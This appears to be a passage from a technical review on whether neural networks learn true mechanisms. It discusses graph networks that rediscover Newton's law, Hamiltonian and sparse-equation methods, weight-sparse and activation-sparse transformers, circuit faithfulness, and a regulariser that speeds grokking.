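Duplicated or tangled concepts should matter most where examples are scarce. Kumar and colleagues predicted in 2025 that such "fractured entangled representations" would be especially harmful in new science and new art. A year later, AI models were solving famous open problems in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

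These results refute the strongest form of the prediction, that models' disordered internal representations keep them from doing original work. Either the models represent mathematics in a fairly orderly way, or the disorder did not prevent the discoveries.

The results do not show which of these is true. Very different internals could produce the same correct proof, as with the two skulls. Mathematics also gives a disordered model ways to compensate. The model can write down intermediate steps, so that later steps depend on the written text as well as on its internal representation of a concept. It can also test an idea and, if the idea fails, try another. Art has no comparable test, and in much of science the test is a slow experiment.

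The results also do not show what harm disorder may have done. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a later model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that it solved or made progress on 372 of them. A model with better-organised concepts might have solved more, or needed less training to solve the same number. Howe and Wingate could measure such harm because they had a matching model that learned only one code, but no such comparison exists for the models that produced these proofs.

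A model's success in mathematics is also limited evidence that it represents the mechanisms of the physical world. A text can contain the whole mechanism of a mathematical object, because a definition states everything that makes the object what it is, but a description of a storm leaves most of the mechanism out. Even within mathematics, a more direct test would be to give a capable model the same lemma in several notations, change the activity that encodes the lemma in one notation, and check whether the model's proofs in the other notations change.

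## Training that builds in assumptions about the system

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits had to learn everything about motion from lists of positions. Researchers can instead give a network part of the mechanism through its architecture or an extra term in the loss. Limiting a transformer to the last two positions, which made the force easier to read from the network, built in a mild assumption of this kind. Stronger assumptions can produce a network whose parts match the parts of the system, but the designer built in some of that match.

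### A network made of bodies and forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained *graph networks* on simulated particles that push or pull on one another. A graph network consists of nodes, which here stand for particles, and connections between them. It predicts a particle's acceleration in three steps:

1. For each of the other particles, a small network takes the properties of both particles and produces a list of numbers, called a message.
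2. The graph network adds up the messages.
3. A second small network takes the total and the particle's own properties, and gives the acceleration.

This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. However, the researchers trained the networks only on accelerations, and nothing required the messages to be forces.

A perfect network's messages must at least contain the forces. Leaving mass aside, let N be the second small network, and let e₁ and e₂ be the messages from two particles that exert forces f₁ and f₂. If the predictions are right for one particle and for two, then

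N(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = N(e₁) + N(e₂).

A continuous function with this property can only compute weighted sums. In two dimensions, a force has two components. If each message also has two, N is reversible, and the messages are the forces measured along different, possibly stretched, axes. If each message has 100 components, 98 of its dimensions have no effect on N's output and can contain anything.

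Cranmer and colleagues tried three ways of removing this spare room. One was to limit each message to two numbers. The other two kept 100 numbers. The first of these pushed the messages towards a standard Gaussian distribution, but its predictions were the least accurate on every system. The second penalised large messages. Apart from a tiny penalty on the weights, the loss was then

average error in acceleration + 0.01 × average message size,

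where a message's size is the sum of its components' absolute values. To compare the messages with the true forces, the researchers tried to predict the two most variable message components from a weighted sum of the force components. These are the results in two dimensions:

| Messages | Test loss, springs | Match with force (R²), springs | Test loss, charges | Match with force (R²), charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
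| 100 numbers | 0.047 | 0.03 | 49 | 0.02 |
| 2 numbers | 0.046 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.95 |
| 100 numbers with penalty | 0.045 | 1.00 | 52 | 0.00 |

For springs, the three networks in the table predicted about equally well, but only the two constrained ones produced messages that matched the forces. The unconstrained network probably contained the forces too, as a weighted sum of its 100 components, so the constraint may have changed the form of the representation more than its content. For electric charges, of the two constraints, only the fixed message size produced matching messages. Fixing the size builds in the number of dimensions the force has.

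### From learned forces to a formula

Cranmer and colleagues then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the messages. Searching for a formula for the whole system at once would be impractical, because if each of two nested functions could be any of a billion formulas, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations to try. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, there are only two billion formulas to try.

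The search favours formulas that greatly reduce the error for little extra complexity. For the springs, it found approximately

message component = (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r),

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the direct distance. This is correct for springs with a natural length of 1, because the two components of the force are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r).

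Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the real Solar System. They trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. It did not receive their masses. Each body had one adjustable number, which training set along with the weights. The researchers supplied several assumptions:

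- Bodies act on each other in pairs, and the forces add up.
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its adjustable number (Newton's second law).
- The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite (Newton's third law).
- The law is the same everywhere and in every direction. The network received only the bodies' relative positions, and the researchers rotated the data at random during training.

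They also expressed distances as logarithms, gave the formula search the distance between bodies as a ready-made input, and let it use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The search tested more than 100 million formulas, and Newton's law of gravitation scored best. The adjustable numbers differed from the true masses by about 9 per cent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the learned force with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after several months.

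The assumptions already determined much of the answer. If a force depends on two bodies' relative position and has no preferred direction, it must act along the line between them. The assumptions left open how the force's strength depends on the distance and on the two adjustable numbers.

The third law also allows the network to recover masses. A body's acceleration due to gravity depends on the other body's mass, not its own. Without the third law, the adjustable number could therefore be the square of the mass. A force of Gm₁²m₂/r² on the first body, divided by m₁², gives the correct acceleration of Gm₂/r². But the force on the second body would then be Gm₂²m₁/r², and the two forces would be unequal unless the masses were the same.

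So the network discovered a law of force and a set of masses within a framework that already contained the ideas of force and mass. The transformer trained on orbits had no such framework, and Vafa and colleagues found five different wrong formulas for its force. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they built these ideas in, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions.

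### Networks that conserve energy

Another approach assumes that energy is conserved, without specifying the forces. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a network that takes positions q and momenta p and outputs one number, H, which plays the role of the total energy. Hamilton's equations from classical mechanics then give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Training compares these rates with the observed ones, using the loss

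(∂H/∂p − dq/dt)² + (∂H/∂q + dp/dt)².

H cannot change during the predicted motion, because its rate of change is (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0. This loss needs measurements of every variable, which are often unavailable for real systems. *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations* (2026) proposes a different loss to avoid this problem.

These networks often predict better than unconstrained ones, but Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, found that conservation of energy does not explain the advantage. Among networks that predicted a system's path equally well, those with an energy function were no better at conserving the true energy. A Hamiltonian network conserves its own H, which may differ from the true energy. The loss depends only on the slopes of H, and small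 errors in slope can add up to a large error in value.

Most of the advantage came from the simpler assumption that position changes at a rate given by velocity, so forces affect position only by changing the velocity. When Gruver and colleagues built this into ordinary networks, so that they had to learn only the acceleration, the gap mostly disappeared. The energy function still helped when the data described a system by its joint angles, probably because the energy formula is then much simpler than the equations of motion.

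An assumption can therefore improve predictions without the network learning what its designers had in mind. It can also be false for the system being modelled. Drag removes energy from a pendulum, and the energy-based networks fitted pendulums with drag poorly unless they had an extra term for drag. They did worse than unconstrained networks on every simulated walking robot tested, where motors add energy and feet hit the ground. In results from Cranmer and colleagues, an energy-based graph network had a lower loss than the one with penalised messages on springs in two dimensions (0.016 compared with 0.045), but a slightly higher loss on damped springs (0.35 compared with 0.30).

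### Choosing terms from a list

Sparse equation discovery, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz described in 2016, does not need a neural network. The researcher lists terms that might appear in an equation, such as x, x² and x³, and the method fits a coefficient to each while trying to set most of them to zero. One version minimises

(dx/dt − c₁f₁(x) − c₂f₂(x) − …)² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …),

averaged over the data, where the f's are the listed terms, the c's are their coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is an equation that people can read directly, but it can contain only terms from the list.

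One example is a frictionless pendulum whose angular acceleration is −sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical in radians. If the list contains only powers of θ, the method can choose something close to −θ + θ³/6. This is accurate to within 0.0003 for swings of up to half a radian. At 3 radians, when the pendulum is almost upside down, the true acceleration is −0.14 but the formula gives +1.5, which is ten times too strong and in the wrong direction. A false assumption about energy tends to produce a poor fit, but data from small swings would not reveal that the list lacked the right term.

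### A good fit with the wrong diffusion

Biologists often know which processes are at work but not their exact form. Cells may spread out, drift and multiply, for example, at rates that depend on how crowded they are. Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks*, write this as

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x [D(u) ∂u/∂x − uV(u)] + uG(u),

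where u is the density at position x and time t, and the unknown functions D, V and G describe spreading, drift and growth. These functions are the "operators" of the title. One network learns a smooth version of the density, and a separate network learns each unknown function. All of them train together on the loss

w₁ × (error on the data) + w₂ × (error in the equation) + w₃ × (error at the boundaries).

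Each error is an average of squared differences. For the equation error, these are the differences between the equation's two sides at randomly chosen positions and times.

The choice of weights can determine whether the method finds the right mechanism. Crossley and colleagues simulated a substance that spreads faster where it is denser, with D(u) = 3u², and kept w₁ at 1. With w₂ at 0.0001, the first network fitted the data closely, but the learned D was clearly wrong. The equation contributed so little to the loss that correcting D would barely have reduced it. With w₂ at 1,000, the networks satisfied the equation but fitted the data poorly. Values between about 0.1 and 1 worked best.

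The fit does not reveal the first failure, so Crossley and colleagues recommend a second check that does not require knowing the true D. They use the learned functions to solve the equation forward from the fitted starting density, then compare the result with the data. With the wrong D, the result did not match the data. Repeating the training from different random starts also helps, because functions that vary widely between runs are unreliable.

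A network can still pass the forward test without having learned the true functions. In a case with both spreading and drift, the forward solution followed the true density near its peak for most network sizes, although the learned functions differed noticeably from the true ones. Crossley and colleagues note that different combinations of functions can produce almost the same densities when data are sparse. The data also provide little information about densities that never occur in them. The researchers simulated all their data in one dimension and specified in advance which of the three processes were present.

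### Separating variables by what they affect

Training can also include an assumption about how latent variables affect the data, without describing the system's laws. The LeJEPA theorem leaves an unknown rotation, so every output may mix a lamp's position with its brightness. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes this rotation by assuming that each latent variable affects a different set of observed quantities. These sets may overlap, and one may contain another.

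The method starts with a trained network and does not reconstruct its input. At a number of sample points, it uses nearby examples to estimate a table B, which records how much each observed quantity changes with each of the network's outputs. It then looks for the rotation R that minimises

the average over the sample points of ‖BRᵀ‖₁,

where Rᵀ is the transpose of R and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a table's entries. Suppose one sensor measures only the lamp's position and another only its brightness. With the true variables, the table has two entries of 1 and two of 0, which add up to 2. If the outputs are rotated by 45 degrees, all four entries have a size of 0.71 and the sum is 2.83. Minimising the sum therefore undoes the rotation.

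Zheng and colleagues prove that counting the non-zero entries, instead of adding up their sizes, identifies every latent variable up to order and sign. The proof also assumes that the effects of different variables on the same quantity never cancel out in a fixed proportion. This excludes, for example, a sensor that adds position and brightness, because changing both in the right proportion would leave its reading unchanged.

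In experiments, the method recovered individual variables almost perfectly when the assumptions held. On networks trained from images, it did as well as a rotation chosen using the true variables. When two variables affected exactly the same quantities, it could separate them from the other variables but not from each other, as the theory predicts.

Such pairs seem easy to find in raw pixels, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that they might not occur in the real world. In a film that shows only a glowing lamp, moving or dimming the lamp can change any pixel the lamp can reach. Two objects that can appear anywhere in a picture raise the same problem. The theorem gives no guarantee in these cases, but the method might still work if the effects differ enough in size or if the observed quantities are not pixels.

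DSReg also depends on the first stage of training, because a rotation cannot straighten a curved representation or restore a variable that the network left out. LeJEPA's representations had both faults when its assumptions failed. Zheng and colleagues have tested DSReg only on simulated and rendered data. Zhao and Ting (2026) write in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that it is an open question whether networks can separate the physical factors in real astronomical surveys.

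### When nobody knows the mechanism

Most of these experiments recover something that the researchers already knew, which makes it easier to choose helpful assumptions. Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers into clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. Their data came from a simulation of the universe. A graph network followed by a formula search gave

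δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M),

where δ is the excess density, M is the halo's mass and the C's are constants. The quantity e adds up contributions from neighbouring halos, which increase with a neighbour's mass and decrease with its distance. The formula was new, and its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that the researchers had designed by hand.

They then repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and found the same formula with different constants. The network was more accurate than the formula on the halos used for training, with an error of 0.063 compared with 0.081. But on the excluded halos the formula was more accurate, with an error of 0.089 compared with the network's 0.142.

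This is good evidence that the method can find a useful regularity that nobody had specified. It is less clear that it found a mechanism, because the formula describes where matter is at one moment, not how gravity gathered it there. The researchers also chose the inputs and assumed that the neighbours' contributions can be added together.

This dependence on human choices dates back to the start of the field. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes BACON, an early program that rediscovered scientific laws by looking for constant ratios and products among measured quantities. According to the paper, nobody has yet worked out how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify. The Solar System network did this in part, by inferring each body's mass from the body's effect on others. But its designers had already decided that each body should have exactly one such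 number, and that acceleration should be force divided by it.

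## Training that rewards sparse, regular or readable internals

The network that rediscovered Newton's law of gravitation had much of Newton's framework built into it. Nobody can supply an equivalent framework for most data, such as computer code or children's stories. Some researchers instead reward a general kind of order, such as few connections, few active units or regular patterns of activity, and leave the network to learn the system from the data.

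Many of these training methods are meant to reduce *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has units, so that each unit takes part in many unrelated concepts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced superposition deliberately by training a more compact, ordinary layer to imitate a wide layer whose units mostly had clear meanings. Each unit in the compact layer mixed about 150 units of the wide one.

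A network without superposition should be easier to read. But a heuristic can be easy to read too, so readability alone does not show that a network follows the mechanism.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number kept over roughly the first half of training, until the sparsest networks had about one non-zero weight in 1,000. When each unit has so few connections, the network cannot easily spread a concept across many units.

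To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the network has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which kind opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
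2. They trained the switches, but not the network's weights, to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on. A node that is off stays at its average activity whatever the input.
3. They counted the non-zero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

Circuits in a sparse network had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense network with a similar training loss, at the same accuracy on the tasks. Some of this difference is automatic, because most pairs of nodes in a sparse network are not connected. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely reduced performance, so the circuits were also necessary for the tasks.

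The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit therefore follows Python's rule that a string closes with the same kind of mark that opened it, at least for the strings in the task. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working out each one.

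Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. Making a network wider without adding non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers have not managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

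### A readable circuit that miscounts brackets

Another of the three circuits determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The answer depends on the list's nesting depth, a latent variable much like the counter's position. Each opening bracket raises the depth by one, and each closing bracket lowers it by one.

One attention head in the circuit estimates the depth by taking a signal that marks opening brackets and averaging it over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

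Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the circuit classifies both correctly. If the nested list continues to 40 tokens without another bracket, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit classifies it as flat. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the average after ten tokens is 0.2 and the circuit classifies the list as nested.

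Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the complete network. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on long lists.

In this case, the sparse network had learned a readable heuristic rather than the rule. The dense networks failed similarly, which suggests that sparsity did not bring the network any closer to the rule. Sparsity did make the heuristic's weakness much easier to find, which helps anyone who has to rely on the network.

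### When the circuit and the network disagree

A circuit is a good guide to a network only if the complete network works in the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this with small sparse networks trained on simple stories. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, which avoids the automatic advantage sparse networks have when connections are counted. Sparse networks still had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but on a third task only some of them did.

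The original task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense version, in which the correct word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the real task. The network had no reason to learn this rule, so the search must have created most of this ability by choosing which nodes to switch off.

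A further test compared a rule with a heuristic. In a sentence like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", because it refers to the first person. The sentences that Drori used to find circuits always named a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by following the rule, which is to match the gender of the first name, or the heuristic, which is to choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The two methods give different pronouns when both names have the same gender.

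The complete network was right 89 per cent of the time when the two names had opposite genders and 81 per cent when they had the same gender, so it mostly matched the first name. Drori repeated the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit accurate enough to count. Many of these circuits contained only the heuristic and got almost every same-gender sentence wrong, even though the complete network had learned something close to the rule.

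These results are stronger evidence of a problem with the search than with sparse training. Drori set switched-off nodes to zero rather than their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. A search that can choose exactly which nodes to remove may also find nodes whose effects conveniently cancel. A reader of the post suggested testing a circuit by switching off random or deliberately difficult selections of the other nodes.

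Comparing circuits between networks raises similar problems. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, which follow known rules. They compared circuits from a dense network with circuits from one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Their apparent overlap in attention heads was much greater, but it fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

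Some components of their sparse networks did have specialised roles. These components belonged to the circuit for proofs that combine several rules but not to the circuits for the separate rules. Removing them made the network worse at the combined proofs but left its accuracy on the single-rule proofs largely intact.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when each individual weight matters instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, find the passages in a large sample of text where the network's predictions change most, and show them to a language model. The language model writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages have in common.

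They test each guess by restoring the weight in only some places. Suppose the loss is 2.340 with the weight and 2.350 without it. If restoring the weight only where the guess applies lowers the loss to 2.341, that recovers 90 per cent of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the guess does not apply lowers the loss to 2.349, that recovers 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so here it is 0.9. A weight passes if its best guess scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

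These are the proportions of non-zero weights that passed, first on the text that the language model had read and then reliably across ten samples of new text:

| Network | Text used for the guess | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21% | 10% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12% | 0.4% |

The large falls show that a description can easily fit the passages it was based on. The difference between sparse and dense networks remained under the stricter test, and also when three other language models wrote the guesses.

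One weight in the Python network matters mainly at the words "import" and "from". A unit that responds to numbers has nine incoming weights, some of which separately handle numbers of one, two or three digits. Nearly all the successful descriptions concern a single token or its immediate neighbours, and none concerns a state that persists through the text, such as being inside an open string. The method would probably miss a weight that tracked such a state, because it shows the language model only eight tokens on either side. The results are good evidence that many weights in sparse networks have a recognisable function, but they provide little evidence about whether the network tracks latent variables such as nesting depth.

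### Joining sparse and dense parts

A network does not have to be sparse throughout. The networks from Gao and colleagues contain one dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. People can understand this table without knowing anything else about the network, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's work as joining a sparse core to a dense output layer, but their own account of the experiments mentions only a sparse network and a separate dense one.

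Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense network with a sparse one. They trained the sparse network alongside it, with simple maps called bridges that convert each network's activity into the other's before every attention or feed-forward step. The loss rewarded accurate conversion, and it also rewarded matching the dense network's usual output when a computation began in one network and finished in the other.

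They then changed the activity that encodes the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and translated the change into the dense one. The dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The translated changes can control the dense network's output, but as with the carried 1 in Llama 3.1, this does not prove that the network normally relies on that activity.

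### Allowing few units to respond

Sparse weights limit which units can affect each other. Another approach limits how many units can respond at once, usually through the activation function, the non-linear step after each weighted sum. An early example, SoLU, strengthens a layer's most active units relative to the rest. Korznikov and colleagues point out that this can hide a unit's secondary meanings without removing them, because weak activity still reaches later layers.

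They trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories, using their own activation function, which keeps the strongest few units and sets the rest to exactly zero. Each feed-forward layer had 8,192 units, with at most eight active for any token. To measure readability, they had a language model describe what made a unit active, then use only that description to judge whether the unit would respond to new passages. Guessing would score 0.5.

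| Network | Units per layer | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| At most eight units active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

The limit on active units therefore accounts for most of the improvement. In this comparison, the network with that limit needed a layer eight times as wide to match the loss of a dense network.

The network predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98 after the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven units, including one that responds to hunger, are enough to keep 95 per cent of that probability. Forcing the hunger unit strongly negative made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely, which shows that the network uses the unit for this sentence. A unit that responded only to a list of words about food and hunger would give the same result, so the test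 does not show whether the network represents what hunger does to a character.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. Before each feed-forward layer, the network must rewrite its activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large fixed set. Storing all those directions would take too much memory, so the network calculates each one from its index when it is used. Training took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense network of similar ability, compared with 100 to 1,000 times for sparse weights.

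Mack and colleagues distinguish the features a network uses in its computation from the true properties of the data, such as whether a word is a noun. Their design guarantees that the network uses its features, because nothing else can pass through the bottleneck. Experiments are still needed to test whether those features match properties of the data.

Training can also make attention sparse. In an example from *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a small transformer learned to add two-digit numbers but spread the information about each digit across every position, which made its method very hard to work out. The paper proposes a penalty that concentrates attention on fewer tokens.

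### A second network that rewards regularity

The activity patterns in the disorderly networks that drew skulls had little symmetry. Sheppard and colleagues reward regular patterns by training a second network, which they call a *unified factored organizer* (UFO), alongside the main one. The UFO is an autoencoder, which compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs the activity from them. It can reconstruct symmetrical or repetitive patterns much more accurately than irregular ones.

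The main network minimises

task loss + λ × (the UFO's average squared reconstruction error),

where λ sets the strength of the pressure towards regularity. It starts at zero, so that the network can begin to learn its task first. Before the UFO receives the activity, the method rescales it to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, the main network could reduce the error by making all its activity tiny.

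The UFO trains at the same time as the main network, but at each step it trains only on the activity that it already reconstructs best. In most experiments, this is eventually the best-reconstructed tenth. If the UFO trained on the activity it reconstructs worst, it would gradually learn to reproduce irregular patterns, and training would not push the main network to change them. The main network's loss still includes all the reconstruction errors.

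Sheppard and colleagues first tried this on a butterfly from Picbreeder. In one version, the UFO compressed a single unit's activity for all 65,536 pixels into two numbers. In another, it compressed a whole layer's activity for one pixel into four numbers. Both versions produced many more symmetrical units than ordinary training did.

The results varied with the random start. The two networks that the paper shows drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than an unregularised network did. They were also organised differently from the evolved network. One had many near-copies of the same regular patterns, and the other had many units that repeated the butterfly's outline, so neither seems to meet Kumar and colleagues' ideal of representing each concept once. Changing one weight at a time, as in the skull experiment, would show whether the wings now open and close together.

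### Faster grokking

Sheppard and colleagues then trained small transformers on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 problems and testing on the rest. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to answer 99 per cent of the test problems correctly. The UFO worked best when it compressed the transformer's attention rather than its units' activity. The table gives the median number of steps when weight decay was combined with a UFO that compressed either one attention connection across all the problems or a whole layer's attention on one problem.

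| UFO | One connection, all problems | Whole layer, one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on what it reconstructs best | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Trains on everything | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Never trains | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 33,000 |

The largest speed-up over weight decay alone was about twelvefold. Selective training clearly helped, but even a random, unchanging UFO gave a threefold speed-up when it compressed whole layers. Part of the benefit therefore comes from compression itself and doesn't depend on learning what regular activity looks like.

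Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a speed-up of about 114 times. However, only six of the eight runs with this UFO succeeded, compared with all eight without it. Compressing whole layers succeeded in all eight runs and still gave a speed-up of about 78 times.

These figures count the transformer's training steps and leave out the computation the UFO adds to each one. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the UFO's settings by trial and error but kept weight decay at 0.03, partly because the transformer groks reliably in about 100,000 steps at that setting. Stronger weight decay also speeds up grokking, so a higher setting might have narrowed the gap.

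The version that follows one component across all the problems needs a place for every possible input, which is feasible for 9,312 problems but not for language. The version that compresses whole layers avoids this difficulty. Both versions currently require inputs of fixed length in which each position has a fixed role.

Grokking is the best evidence so far that rewarding regularity can help a network find a general rule. The transformers trained without the UFO also found a general solution, but later, so the experiment does not show that a UFO would lead a network to the rule in a task where ordinary training settles permanently on a heuristic.

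### Named concepts, short connections and prescribed algorithms

Three other methods reward a more specific kind of order.

A *concept bottleneck* makes a network estimate concepts that people have chosen, then compute its answer from those estimates alone. To identify a bird, for example, the network might estimate its wing colour and beak shape, then use only those estimates to name the species. The loss includes errors in both the estimates and the final answer, so people have to label the concepts in the training data. The bottleneck ensures that the network uses readable variables, but it doesn't control how the network computes them. A network could still infer the shape of a beak from the trees in the background.

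A penalty on connection length gives every unit a position in an imaginary space and adds to the loss

λ × the sum of (size of weight × length of connection).

A weight of 0.5 between units four steps apart adds as much to the penalty as a weight of 2 between neighbours. Units that work together therefore tend to end up close to each other, and distinct computations can form visibly separate clusters. The penalty is lower for computations with few long connections, whether or not they follow the system's rules.

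Researchers can also train a network to match a given causal model by using the swaps that test causal abstraction as a training objective. In the task with two pairs of objects, they would decide in advance which units should record whether the first pair matches. During training, they would copy those units' activity from one input to another and penalise the network whenever its answer differed from the causal model's after the same swap.

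This method pushes a network towards a mechanism more directly than the others do, but only because people have already specified the mechanism. If they specify a heuristic instead, the network will learn to implement that. The network may also fail to match what they specified on kinds of input that the training swaps did not cover.

### Telling a readable rule from a readable heuristic

Sparse training can produce a readable heuristic, as in the bracket circuit, or a readable rule, as in the quotation-mark circuit. Neither example shows whether sparsity makes the rule more likely than in a dense network. Limiting connections could even favour a heuristic when it needs fewer components than the rule, as the single-stage sorting method did.

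The sorting task would therefore be a good test. Researchers could train many networks from the same starting weights, some normally and others with sparse weights, few active units or a UFO, then compare them on lists of closely packed numbers, where the two methods give different answers. If 60 per cent of the sparse networks passed and 26 per cent of the ordinary ones did, sparsity would have favoured the general method. If the proportions were equal, sparsity would only have made whichever method a network learned easier to see.

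The tests would have to use complete networks as well as extracted circuits, because Drori's circuits often followed a different rule than the networks they came from. It would also help to repeat the comparison on the counter, using sequences on which the fifty-move rule fails.
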